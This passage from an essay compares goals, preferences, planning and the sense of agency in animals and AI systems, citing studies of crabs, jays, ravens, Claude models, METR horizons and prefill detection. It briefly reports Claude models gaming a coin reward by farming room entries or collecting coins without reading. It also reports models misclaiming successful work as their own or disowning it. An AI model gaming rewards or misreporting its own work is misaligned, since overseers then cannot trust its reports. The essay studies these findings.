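
The line between assigned and self-generated goals is also less sharp than the argument suggests. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, played better as its developers removed human input, according to Chai and Railton. It found its own way of playing, but the developers still set the goal of winning. In the o3 run with the ants, the model also chose the project. People similarly turn a general wish for company or respect into a particular plan. Humans and other animals can also change their ultimate goals, as Chai and Railton note, while people still specify most of the ultimate goals that AI agents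 pursue.

### Preferences that cost something

Being willing to give something up for an option is better evidence of a preference than saying you prefer it. Researchers who study animals use this idea in *motivational trade-off* tests, which set one need against another.

In *Pain experience in hermit crabs?* (2009), Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave some hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Only shocked crabs came out, and fewer came out of the types of shell that hermit crabs prefer. Most crabs stayed in, and when the experimenters then offered a new shell, the shocked crabs were more likely to move into it and inspected it for less time first. The crabs seemed to be weighing the shock against the quality of the shell, which a simple reflex wouldn't do.

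A fairly simple rule could still produce the first result. Let $s$ be the strength of the shock and $q$ the quality of the shell. A crab might leave whenever

$$s > \theta + kq,$$

where evolution has fixed the numbers $\theta$ and $k$. Following this rule wouldn't require any feeling of pain. The crabs' later haste is harder to explain in this way, because the shock was over by then, so the rule would also need some kind of memory. Even so, the experiment doesn't show that the crabs felt pain, and it wasn't designed to find out where their taste in shells came from.

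Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, adapted the idea for three Claude models. They first asked each model 300 times what it would like to talk about. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often mentioned consciousness, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to mention AI and creativity. They then built a virtual hallway with four rooms, each containing 20 letters for the model to read and answer. One room had letters on the topics the model had mentioned most, one had coding problems, one had repetitive chores, and one had criticism of the model. After a tour of the rooms, the model could move freely between them.

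In some sessions, coins were introduced after the model had read four letters. In the *cost* sessions, the model received 200 coins and paid 20 to enter a room for favourite topics, 10 for coding or chores, and 2 for criticism. In the *reward* sessions, it earned 2 coins for entering a room for favourite topics, 10 for coding or chores, and 20 for criticism. Each model had ten cost sessions, ten reward sessions and ten sessions without coins. The table shows the average number of letters read per session.

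| Model | Room | No coins | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Favourite topics | 4.6 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| | Criticism | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Sonnet 4 | Favourite topics | 9.8 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| | Criticism | 2.3 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Favourite topics | 26% of its letters | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| | Criticism | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.8 |

Opus 4 read most about its favourite topics in all three conditions, though only by a small margin when reading criticism earned a higher reward. Sonnet 4 had the strongest preference without rewards, but read more criticism when there were rewards. Sonnet 3.7 had little preference even without rewards, since an equal share would be 25%. With rewards, it repeatedly entered and left the criticism room, collecting an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes. In some sessions, Opus 4 also found a way to collect coins without reading anything. In one session it decided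 not to do this, and stopped visiting rooms almost entirely.

Tagliabue and Dung argue that demand usually falls as prices rise, so a tenfold increase might be expected to drive away nearly all the favourite room's visitors. By this reasoning, even Sonnet 4's reduced share of about a quarter is a sign of a strong preference. The comparison with prices is weak, because the coins could only buy entry to rooms and nobody told the models what the coins were for. The models also paid only on entry, so one payment of 20 coins could have covered all 20 favourite letters. Sonnet 4 apparently didn't understand this, and Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty left, so some of the changes in their behaviour may reflect bad arithmetic.

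Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge the problem with entry fees, but reply that all three models would have maximised coins if only coins had mattered. That is a fair point about Opus 4, but it doesn't show that interest in the topics explains what the models did instead. It would help to also give each model another model's favourite letters, to check whether those letters were more engaging to any model.

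The models' self-reports were less stable than their choices. In a second experiment, Tagliabue and Dung gave the three Claude models and one other a 42-item wellbeing questionnaire, with total scores ranging from 42 to 294. Opus 4 averaged about 178, but 204 when they also told it to put its answers in a block of computer code. Sonnet 3.7's average rose from 210 to 253 when it first had to judge whether an unrelated dialogue was fit for a newspaper. Answers to related questions were mostly consistent within each version of the test, so the models weren't answering at random, but it is hard to tell which version would give the true score. As with the models that worked no better for outcomes they said they preferred, self-reports are a poor substitute for observing behavior.

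Tagliabue and Dung say they are uncertain whether they measured welfare, and they don't claim that the models have experiences. Their results are better evidence that Opus 4 had a fairly stable tendency to choose certain topics. A fairer comparison with the crabs would make the model give up something it needs. For instance, each favourite letter might use up two of the model's remaining actions or delete some of its stored notes. If the model understood the loss and kept choosing those letters, we would have stronger evidence of a real preference. But we still couldn't conclude that the model had set the goal itself, because a developer could train it to give up almost anything for letters about consciousness, much as evolution has made hermit crabs reluctant to leave a good shell.

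## Planning for the future

To reach a goal, an agent may have to do something now that helps only later. Researchers call this planning, but they use the word for three abilities that don't always occur together.

Dung's minimum for planning is the least demanding standard. It requires a learned sensitivity to *instrumental value*, the value something has as a means. A dog shows this sensitivity if it gets excited about its lead only because walks follow. *Search* goes beyond working out the expected value of a single action, because a model-based learner uses its model to try out sequences of steps before acting. *Providing for a future need* means acting now for a need one doesn't yet feel, as people do when they shop for food after a large meal.

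According to Science News' *Bird Plans*, researchers count an animal's behavior as planning only when it provides for a future need. A cat waiting at a mouse hole doesn't qualify, because it is already hunting. Human children get a sense of the future at about two and can plan for it from four or five, according to *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* (Yong, 2008). The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis holds that only humans can provide for a future need, and that anything other animals do about the future is either instinct or a response to what they want now.

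### Jays that store their breakfast

In 2007 Caroline Raby and colleagues tested this hypothesis on eight western scrub-jays. Each evening the jays ate powdered pine nuts, which they couldn't store. They then went without food overnight and spent two hours of the next morning in one of two rooms, one that always had food and one that never did. After three mornings in each, the jays received whole pine nuts and could store them in either room. Yong reports that they stored three times as many in the room that never had food as in the other.

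A jay might simply have learned to associate the room without breakfast with hunger. Raby and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which the jays got breakfast in both rooms, peanuts in one and dog kibble in the other. The jays tended to store each food in the room that usually lacked it.

The jays had only one chance to store food in each experiment, so they couldn't have learned from the results of earlier storing. In other experiments, jays that had eaten their fill of one food still stored it if it was going to be scarce later. But those jays had several rounds of storing and retrieving, and Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021) explain in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future* that they may have repeated whatever had turned out well the first time.

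Sara Shettleworth suggested another explanation for Raby's results. Jays may tend to store each food wherever they have found least of it before. This spreads out each type of food, so a thief that raids one place won't get all of it. A jay can follow this rule without expecting anything about tomorrow.

Amodio and colleagues designed a test on which a planner and a jay that evens out its food would behave differently. They gave Eurasian jays access to one of three rooms each morning. The room changed on a three-day cycle, while food appeared every other day. One group had this schedule:

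| Morning | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | A | B | C | A | B | C | A | B | C | A |
| Food | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

After the ninth morning, the jays could store nuts in all three rooms. If they were planning for the next morning, they should have chosen room A, where they could expect no breakfast. They should have preferred room B if they were evening out food across the rooms, because they had found food only once there, compared with twice each in A and C.

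The six jays that completed the test mostly did not store food in the pattern expected from either planning or evening out. One stored nine nuts in one room and eight in each of the others. Amodio and colleagues compared the explanations statistically and gave a probability of 0.72 to the room making no difference, 0.16 to evening out and 0.002 to planning. An earlier version of the test, with two foods, had the same outcome.

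This test was much harder than Raby's because a planner had to keep track of two overlapping cycles. The Eurasian jays also lived in a group and could see other birds using the same rooms. So their failure doesn't show that scrub-jays can't plan for breakfast, but it leaves the case for planning in jays heavily dependent on one study of eight birds. Amodio and colleagues want researchers to repeat both studies.

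### Tools and tokens for later

Jays store food by nature, so a sceptic can attribute their successes to a specialised instinct. Researchers who work with apes and ravens try to avoid this objection by setting tasks the animals wouldn't meet in the wild.

Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call published the best-known study of planning in apes in 2006. They taught orangutans and bonobos to use a tube or a hook to get a reward out of an apparatus. They then blocked access to the apparatus and let each ape choose between one suitable tool and three useless objects. The ape had to leave for a waiting room and could return after an hour, or after 14 hours in one experiment. If it had taken the suitable tool, it could then use the tool to get the reward. The apes chose the suitable tool more often than the 25% expected from guessing.

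Mulcahy and Call added an experiment to check for simple conditioning. New apes received a reward just for bringing the right tool back, without having to use it. They brought it back on only 2 of 16 occasions, which Mulcahy and Call took as a sign that the other apes had been planning to use their tools. But in this version the tool had no obvious connection with the reward, so an animal that learns by association would probably have struggled too.

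Other researchers used tokens that an ape could swap for food. In *Great apes can defer exchange*, chimpanzees and orangutans successfully swapped tokens for food after a considerable delay, although an earlier study had found that they couldn't. The paper doesn't claim that the apes were planning. After so much training, an ape might pick the token just because it had often led to food, and only later remember that it had something to trade.

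Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, tested five ravens on a tool-use task and a bartering task. Four birds did each task, and three did both. Ravens don't habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild. The birds learned to open a box with a stone and to give a person a bottle cap in exchange for food. They could also learn that certain other objects were useless. Later, when neither the box nor the trading partner was there, each bird chose from a tray that held the useful item and three useless ones. In experiments 3 and 4, the tray also held a small treat that the bird could eat at once.

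| Experiment | Wait before use | Stone | Bottle cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | Chosen and used in 79% of trials | 143 of 144 chosen, 78% of those traded |
| 2 | 17 hours | Chosen and used in 89% of trials | Chosen and traded in 96% of trials |
| 3, with a treat | 15 minutes | Chosen in 74% of trials | Chosen in 73% of trials |
| 4, with a treat | None | Chosen in 100% of trials | Chosen in 100% of trials |

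When the tray held a treat but no useful item, the ravens always took the treat, so they did want it.

Kabadayi and Osvath give two arguments that the ravens were planning rather than acting from habit. First, in experiment 1 the ravens chose the useful item on all eight of their first trials, before they could have learned what choosing it would lead to after a delay, and they went on to use it on six of those trials. Second, they chose it more often in experiment 4 than in experiment 3. If the stone had become attractive in itself, the difference in waiting time between the two experiments shouldn't have mattered.

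### What association can do

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated the ape and raven studies with a learner that cannot imagine the future at all. It stores a value $v$ for each action towards an object, like the habitual rat, but it also stores a value $w$ for each object or situation. When an action leads to a new situation, both values move towards what that situation is worth:

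$$v \leftarrow v + \alpha\,(u' + w' - v), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(u' + w' - w)$$

Here $u'$ is the inborn value of the new situation and $w'$ is the value it has acquired through learning. Lind set the learning rate $\alpha$ to 0.2 and the inborn value of the good food to 6.

The second value lets the learner work backwards from a reward. The first time a simulated raven trades a bottle cap, only the trade and the sight of the person gain value. The next time, picking up the cap leads to the sight of the person, which already has value, so picking it up starts to gain value too. Psychologists call this process *conditioned reinforcement*. Animal trainers rely on it when they reward an animal with a click that it has learned to link with food.

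The real ravens had 35 training trials with the cap. With Lind's settings, that many trials raise the value of picking it up from 1 to about 5.98. Five unrewarded encounters lower the value of each useless object from 1 to 0.33. Lind gave the small treat an inborn value of 2. The learner picks each option with a probability proportional to $e^{v}$, so its chance of taking the cap when a treat is on the tray is roughly

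$$\frac{e^{5.98}}{e^{5.98} + e^{2} + 3e^{0.33}} \approx 0.97.$$

(This leaves out small details, such as the penalty Lind attached to each action.) The learner turns down a treat for something better without representing what that is. If it stores only $v$, it comes to prefer the treat, because food never directly follows picking up the cap.

Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each study, and they reproduced the main patterns, including the ravens' higher success rate. The ravens had more training than the apes and could learn beforehand which objects were useless. The simulated animals also did best in experiment 4, where food could follow the choice immediately. That weakens the argument from waiting times, since the learned value of a choice also depends on how soon the reward follows. Experiment 4 also came last, when the ravens had had the most practice.

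The simulation does less well on some details. The real ravens chose the small treat over the cap more often than the simulated ones did, and they did better with the stone. Lind also had to guess the animals' starting values and how much they preferred the good food. A more serious gap is that the simulation assumes everyday skills such as holding on to objects, so it better explains why a raven would choose the cap than why the raven would look after it. On those first trials the ravens had to keep the item for 15 minutes, and they hid it for later, which they had never done with these items before.

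Mathias Osvath and Can Kabadayi defended their interpretation against earlier critics in 2018. They defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures that one can't currently perceive, in areas where one has no inborn predisposition. Lind points out that the simulated learner also meets this definition. The review *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* treats the raven question as open, but argues that association can't explain everything birds do. For example, chicks with no relevant experience can get around a barrier by first moving away from what they want. This is evidence of an inborn ability, but it doesn't show that ravens search through possible futures.

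Both sides can agree that ravens and apes have learned which items are useful for getting something else, but they disagree about whether the animals do anything more. To find out, an experimenter could train ravens equally with the stone and the cap, then show them whether the box or the trading partner is waiting in the next room before they choose between the two items. Both items would have the same history of reward, so a bird that chose correctly on its first trial would have to be using its knowledge of the coming situation. The experimenter should score only choices made before any further reward, as in a devaluation test.

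### Programs that search

Lind introduces the simulation by noting that AI researchers credit associative learning with beating people at chess and Go, while many animal researchers consider it too simple to explain clever behavior in birds. But AlphaGo and AlphaZero also searched through possible moves, so their success doesn't show what learned values can do without search.

A program that searches builds a tree. The current position is the trunk, each legal move is a branch, and each reply is a smaller branch. The tree soon becomes too big to examine completely. With about 35 legal moves per turn, as in a typical chess position, there are already about 1.5 million sequences of four moves. AlphaGo and its successors therefore used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which looks mainly at promising branches. It repeats four steps:

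1. Follow the most promising branches from the current position to the edge of the tree.
2. Add a new position there.
3. Estimate who is likely to win from that position. AlphaGo combined a neural network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game.
4. Update the average result of every move on the path.

To choose a branch, a common version of the method adds a bonus for moves it hasn't tried much. The score of a move is

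$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n},$$

where $Q$ is the move's average result so far, $P$ is how likely a neural network thinks it is to be a good move, $n$ is how often the search has tried it, $N$ is the number of tries for all moves together, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose $c = 1$ and $N = 100$. One move has an average of 0.60, a $P$ of 0.5 and 80 tries, so it scores 0.66. Another has an average of only 0.50 and a $P$ of 0.4, but it has had just 20 tries, so it scores 0.69 and the program looks at it next. At the end, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

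This is search in the full sense, because the program compares possible futures before it moves, which Lind's learner can't do. The programmers gave the program its model of the game by writing in the rules, but a later system, MuZero, learned its own model. Neither system ever has to provide for a future need.

### Planning inside a language model

A language model produces one token at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku looks for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of a line of verse or chooses one earlier. They gave it the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model's second line compared his hunger to a starving rabbit's.

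The researchers had identified patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to particular words or ideas. The patterns for "rabbit" and "habit", two possible rhymes, were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they put in the pattern for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green", although this didn't rhyme.

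These changes show that the early activity helped determine how the line ended. The model had a target ending in advance and chose the words before it to fit. But it did this only about one line ahead, and having two candidate rhymes active at once isn't the same as comparing what each would lead to. The experiment also concerns an old model and a very short text.

Current models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. A model may list several plans, notice that one won't work and try another, which looks much more like search. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured what models can do without written reasoning. Across 43 benchmarks, models like GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. This time horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Models that can write notes and use tools manage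 tasks that take people hours. The two sets of tasks differ, so these times can't be compared precisely, but a good deal of a model's planning probably happens in the text it writes.

In Blocksworld, a classic test of planning, a system has to turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another by moving one block at a time. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved about 98% of a standard set of these problems. When they gave the objects and actions misleading names, it solved only about 53%, although the problems had the same structure. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, gave newer models harder problems from a planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a well-known program built for planning. Disguising the names still lowered every language model's score, though by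 less than in earlier studies.

The names wouldn't affect a conventional planning program, because it uses only the structure of the problem. The drop suggests that language models rely partly on information about familiar objects when they plan. People probably also find a puzzle harder when its words are misleading, so the drop doesn't necessarily show a difference between models and people. Models have improved a lot since GPT-5, so the size of the drop has probably changed.

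### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of how long a task AI agents can handle comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes, not the agent.

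METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes an average of their successful times. It then runs each AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. If $t$ is the human time and $h$ the horizon, one can write the chance of success as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}},$$

where $k$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is 50%. With an invented $k$ of 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of only four hours.

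In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people that long, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By August, it had not added a newer model to its time horizon page.

A horizon of 16 hours refers to how long the tasks take people. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The agent's 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, where OpenAI's agents, for example, still often needed human help.

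METR's measure of task length also doesn't show how far ahead an agent plans. METR excludes long lists of separate problems, so a thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. But its typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault, so nobody could plan all the repairs at the start. An agent might finish the job by remembering what it had tried and choosing one sensible step after another.

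A simple calculation shows how the horizon could grow without any more foresight. Suppose a task consists of $n$ steps, the agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and a single mistake ruins the task. The agent's chance of success is $p^{n}$, so it succeeds half the time when

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and a single mistake makes it fail. Its horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, is about 69 steps when $p = 0.99$ and 693 when $p = 0.999$. Making a tenth as many mistakes therefore gives the agent about ten times the horizon, even if it never thinks beyond the next step. Real agents can often correct their mistakes, which extends the horizon further and doesn't require looking far ahead either. To measure foresight, a researcher would need tasks in which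 an early choice looks good at first but makes success impossible much later.

### How far ahead, and for what

The 17 hours that the ravens waited and the 16 hours in METR's figure measure different things. A raven made one choice and then had to keep a stone overnight. METR's figure is the time a person spends working, during which each decision may depend on earlier ones. The table summarises the evidence for each ability separately.

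| | Humans | Other animals | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned instrumental value | Yes | Yes, probably in many species | Yes, in systems that learn from reward |
| Search through a model | Yes | Disputed, since most results have simpler explanations | Yes in game programs, and probably in language models that write out their reasoning |
| Providing for a future need | Yes | Suggestive evidence in scrub-jays | No clear case |

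Systems differ in degree in how many steps or hours ahead they can plan. A person who saves for retirement looks decades ahead, while the longest delays in the ape and raven experiments were overnight. Game programs examine far more possible moves than a human player can, but only within one game. These comparisons hold only between systems that search through possible actions. If Lind is right about the ravens, a raven and a chess program differ in mechanism, and that difference would remain even if the raven could handle a longer delay.

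There is no clear case of an AI system providing for its own future needs, however far ahead it can plan. A jay stores nuts that it will need when it is hungry in the morning. People also plan for their own later needs, as well as for other people's and sometimes for what will happen after their own deaths. A coding agent, by contrast, usually plans for a task that a user gave it, and nothing it needs for itself depends on the result. The closest parallel may be an agent that writes notes because it is about to lose its record of earlier steps, as GPT-6 Astra had to do on the stricter ARC-AGI-3 harness. Like the jay, it acts now to make up for something it will lack later, but the notes serve the assigned task. A robot that had to charge its battery before a long night would come closer, especially if it had learned to do so while the battery was still full.

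## Recognising one's own actions

An agent carrying out a plan needs to know which changes it caused. If a program stops working, for example, a coding agent needs to know whether its own last edit broke the program or someone else changed the same file. Registering that one's own action caused an event is called the *sense of agency*. A system can have agency without it. A simple chess program, for instance, never checks whether its own choice caused a piece to move.

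### A prediction and a match

The best-known explanation of this sense is the *comparator model*. As the review *Measuring embodiment* describes it, the brain sends a command to the muscles and keeps a copy. An internal model uses the copy to predict what the movement will look and feel like, and the brain compares that prediction with what the senses report. If $u$ is the command, $f(u)$ the prediction and $y$ the sensed result, the brain treats the event as its own doing when

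$$|y - f(u)| < \theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the mismatch it tolerates. Suppose someone pushes a joystick, expects a cursor to move 5 cm to the right, and tolerates an error of 1 cm. A movement of 5.3 cm to the right counts as their own. A movement of 5 cm to the left misses the prediction by 10 cm, so something else must have interfered.

This comparison is automatic. The judgement "I did that" comes later and draws on other information, such as whether the action worked. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) had people steer a moving dot into a square with two keys. In one condition, the computer secretly ignored their wrong key presses. The dot then followed their commands less closely, but they performed better and felt more in control. People seem to take credit for success even when the comparator should detect more mismatches.

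### Measuring it in people

The simplest measure is to ask people how much control they felt. In *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage*, participants had ten seconds to move a blue box onto a green one, then rated their control from 0 to 100. The experimenters varied how much of the time the computer mouse worked, from none to all. *Association of abnormal explicit sense of agency with cerebellar impairment in myoclonus-dystonia* describes a similar game with a half-second lag in one condition and hidden help in another.

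Such ratings measure the judgement, so many researchers use *intentional binding* to get closer to the automatic signal. A person presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the delay. People tend to perceive the delay as shorter when they pressed the key on purpose than when something else moved their finger.

Researchers disagree about what this shortening measures. Some treat it as a sign that the person registered that they had caused the tone. Others think that people perceive any cause and its effect as closer together in time than they are, and point out that the delay can also seem shorter when a machine presses the key.

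Caspar, Desantis and colleagues (2016), in *The Sense of Agency as Tracking Control*, added a step between the action and the tone. Participants first learned which of two finger movements produced which of two tones. Later, each movement also made a robot hand move either the same finger or a different one. Binding was stronger for the expected tone, and the brain's early electrical response to it was weaker, but only when the robot had moved the same finger as the participant.

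The brain therefore seems to track the steps between an action and its result. But this finding doesn't settle the dispute over binding, because a robot that moves the wrong finger also makes it less obvious that the person caused the tone. The weaker brain response is better evidence for a comparator, which should cancel part of what it predicted.

### Which cursor is mine?

Animals can't rate their control, but they can pick out what they are controlling. In *The perception of self-agency in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, Kaneko and Tomonaga (2011) showed three chimpanzees two cursors. One followed the trackball the chimpanzee was moving. The other replayed movements the same chimpanzee had made earlier, so the two couldn't be told apart by style of movement. The chimpanzees picked out the cursor they controlled.

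When the experimenters slightly delayed the cursor or tilted its direction, the apes did worse than chance, according to Live Science's *Amazing! Chimps Play Video Games and Grasp Who's Who*. An ape that simply couldn't tell which cursor it controlled should have been right about half the time, so something must have drawn the apes to the wrong one. Perhaps the replayed cursor sometimes seemed to match their movements better than their own distorted one did. Kaneko suggested that several factors people hardly notice may disrupt a chimpanzee's sense of agency. In the formula, chimpanzees may have a smaller $\theta$, which would be a difference in degree.

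Rhesus monkeys are a more surprising case because they fail the mirror test, in which an animal has to use its reflection to find a mark on its own body. In *Self-agency in rhesus monkeys* (Couchman, 2012), monkeys and people learned to move an icon with a joystick while a second icon partly matched their movements. Both species could identify the icon they controlled, the monkeys at above-chance levels. A follow-up with six monkeys and 40 students, *Humans and monkeys distinguish between self-generated, opposing, and random actions* (Couchman, 2015), added distractors that moved in the opposite direction or at random. Both species used how the cursors looked and how they responded to the joystick to judge which one they controlled.

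In *Launch! Self-agency as a Discriminative Cue for Humans (Homo sapiens) and Monkeys* (Smith, Shaw and colleagues, 2021), people and macaques learned by trial and error to sort events on a screen by whether their own response had launched them. So a monkey can use "I caused it" as an abstract category, or at least something that works like it.

The simpler explanation is that the animals noticed a correlation. *The modal-modular model of animal self-representation* warns that results like these can overlap with ordinary reward learning and sensitivity to which events depend on which. Suppose a monkey's own cursor always follows the joystick and the distractor matches it on half of all moves. The chance that the distractor has matched every move is $0.5^n$ after $n$ moves, or about 3% after five. A monkey rewarded for choosing the better match could do well by comparing the felt position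 of its hand with what it sees, without predicting anything from its motor commands.

An experimenter could test this by having a motor move the joystick while the monkey's hand rests on it. The hand and the cursor would still move together, but the monkey would have sent no command. A monkey that relied on correlation should identify the cursor as its own, while one with a comparator should be less likely to. Whatever the mechanism, the existing results show that the animals can tell what depends on their movements, which is the useful part of the ability.

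### Finding oneself in a video game

De Freitas and colleagues (2023), in *Self-orienting in human and machine learning*, gave a similar problem to people and programs. In several simple games, 124 people had to work out which of the candidates on the screen they controlled before they could play well. They performed close to the best possible level. Well-known reinforcement learning algorithms fell far short of it, although they can learn much more complicated games.

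An efficient player treats each key press as an experiment. Imagine four identical figures, of which three move in one of four directions at random. After one press, each wrong figure has a 1 in 4 chance of having moved the right way. After two presses, the chance that all three have given themselves away is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{16}\right)^3 \approx 0.82.$$

A program trained only on reward doesn't have to learn this strategy. It can learn which key tends to lead to reward in which picture, but that knowledge is of little use if the program controls a different figure next time.

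Those algorithms are a poor guide to current systems. GPT-6 Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3, where players have to discover what the controls do, so it can probably find the figure it controls, though the scores don't measure that ability separately. It may do this differently from people. A language model can write down that it pressed left and the red square moved left, then infer that it controls the square. It reaches that judgement by reasoning and needs no automatic signal.

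### Words the model didn't choose

A language model's most basic action is to produce text. Some developers let users *prefill* a reply by writing its beginning for the model. Lindsey (2026) used prefilling to test whether Anthropic's Claude models could tell their own words from ones that someone had placed in their answers, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in 2025.

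The experiment had four steps:

1. The prompt gave the model an ordinary sentence, for example about a painting hanging crookedly, and asked what word it thought of.
2. The experimenter filled in the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread".
3. The next message asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The model usually called it an accident.
4. In another run, the experimenter added a pattern of activity for "bread" while the model was processing the sentence, before the placed word appeared. The model now often said that it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason.

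Lindsey got the pattern by recording the model's activity just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activity for other words. Each test used 50 random pairs of sentence and word. Adding a pattern for another word, or adding the "bread" pattern after the answer, didn't have the same effect. The model could still copy out the original sentence, so the added activity hadn't replaced the text.

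Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effects, and some other models showed smaller ones. The effect depended on the layer and, in Opus 4.1, was strongest just past the middle of the network. Lindsey's success rate of about 20% for Opus 4.1 comes from a different test in the same paper, in which the model had to notice and name an implanted concept.

Independent researchers have repeated that other test. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduced its main finding in Qwen-32B, an openly available model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reproduced it in two of three models, but those two also often reported an implanted thought when the experimenters had only tampered with the prompt. The models may have been detecting that something was odd without identifying its source.

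This objection is weaker against the placed-word experiment. A model that reacted to anything odd should have objected more after a second intervention, but the "bread" pattern made it object less. However, the pattern was active while the model read the sentence, so it may have made bread seem relevant without creating anything like a memory of intending to say it. Lindsey accepts that a model could consult anything from the original text to a stored prediction of its answer.

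*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026), the closest follow-up, shares an author with the original. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and started its answer for it with "Haggis is". When asked afterwards, the model reported that someone had prefilled the answer. The researchers then replaced its stored activity for the question with activity from a different question, "Describe haggis". In the five subject areas where short prefills reliably triggered a report, the model had given "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. After the replacement, the probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

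Conversely, when the model had chosen its own topic, swapping in activity from a question about another topic could make it disown its answer in all eight areas tested. The swap worked even after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. So the model seems to compare the answer with a stored intention only when asked.

### How often models notice

Placing "bread" after a sentence about a painting makes the test easy. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues used subtler insertions in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). They asked models to choose between two options, such as indie games and blockbusters, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings of the question. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice.

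Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never denied writing text that was its own. With the most effective prompting, it recognised 95% of inserted passages of reasoning. Recognising inserted text and resisting it often did not occur together, as the table shows for Opus 4.5.

| Where the text went | Disowned it but followed it | Didn't disown it but went back to its usual choice |
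|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| An earlier reply | 4% | 28% |
| A passage of reasoning | 11% | 25% |

Models also used misleading cues. Opus 4.5 mentioned hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in another model's messages. On long coding tasks, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded, much as Wen's participants felt more in control when they did well. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the work on these tasks, including most of its own successful work.

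### How close is this to a comparator?

Language models have something like both parts of the human sense of agency. The check that G. and Lindsey found resembles the later judgement, since it compares an earlier intention with the result when the model has to answer a question. They also found a more automatic signal, in that the models they tested were more confident about what came next when reading their own text than when reading another model's. Part of this difference comes from an internal measure of surprise, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model had given to the word it then read. The effect was almost absent in models with about two billion weights and in models that had learned only to predict text. Altering the verdict on prefilling didn't work through this measure of surprise, so the check and the automatic signal seem to be separate mechanisms.

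A language model differs from a comparator mainly in having no copy of the command. Separate software picks each word, and the model only reads it afterwards as input. Suppose the model gives "bread" a probability of 2% and the software picks it. The surprise is $-\ln 0.02$, or about 3.9 nats, the same as if a stranger had typed the word. If a stranger types the word the model gave the highest probability, the model has no sign that someone else wrote it. Given the same text, the model's internal states are the same whoever wrote it, so it can check only whether a word was expected, not whether the word was its own.

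A person's comparator can make mistakes too, for example when someone else's movement happens to match the prediction. But a person also has a trace of having sent a command, which a bare language model lacks. On the definition used here, this is a difference in kind, although both systems compare an expectation with a result.

A harness can supply what is missing by keeping a log of the commands it carried out. Whether the agent then recognises its own actions or only looks them up depends on whether the log counts as part of the agent. A coding agent comes closer still to recognising its own actions if it states what a command should do, runs it and checks the result against its prediction. One could test the agent as Kaneko and Tomonaga tested their chimpanzees, by letting a second program edit the same files, hiding the log and asking the agent which changes were its own.

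## Acting for reasons and reflecting on them

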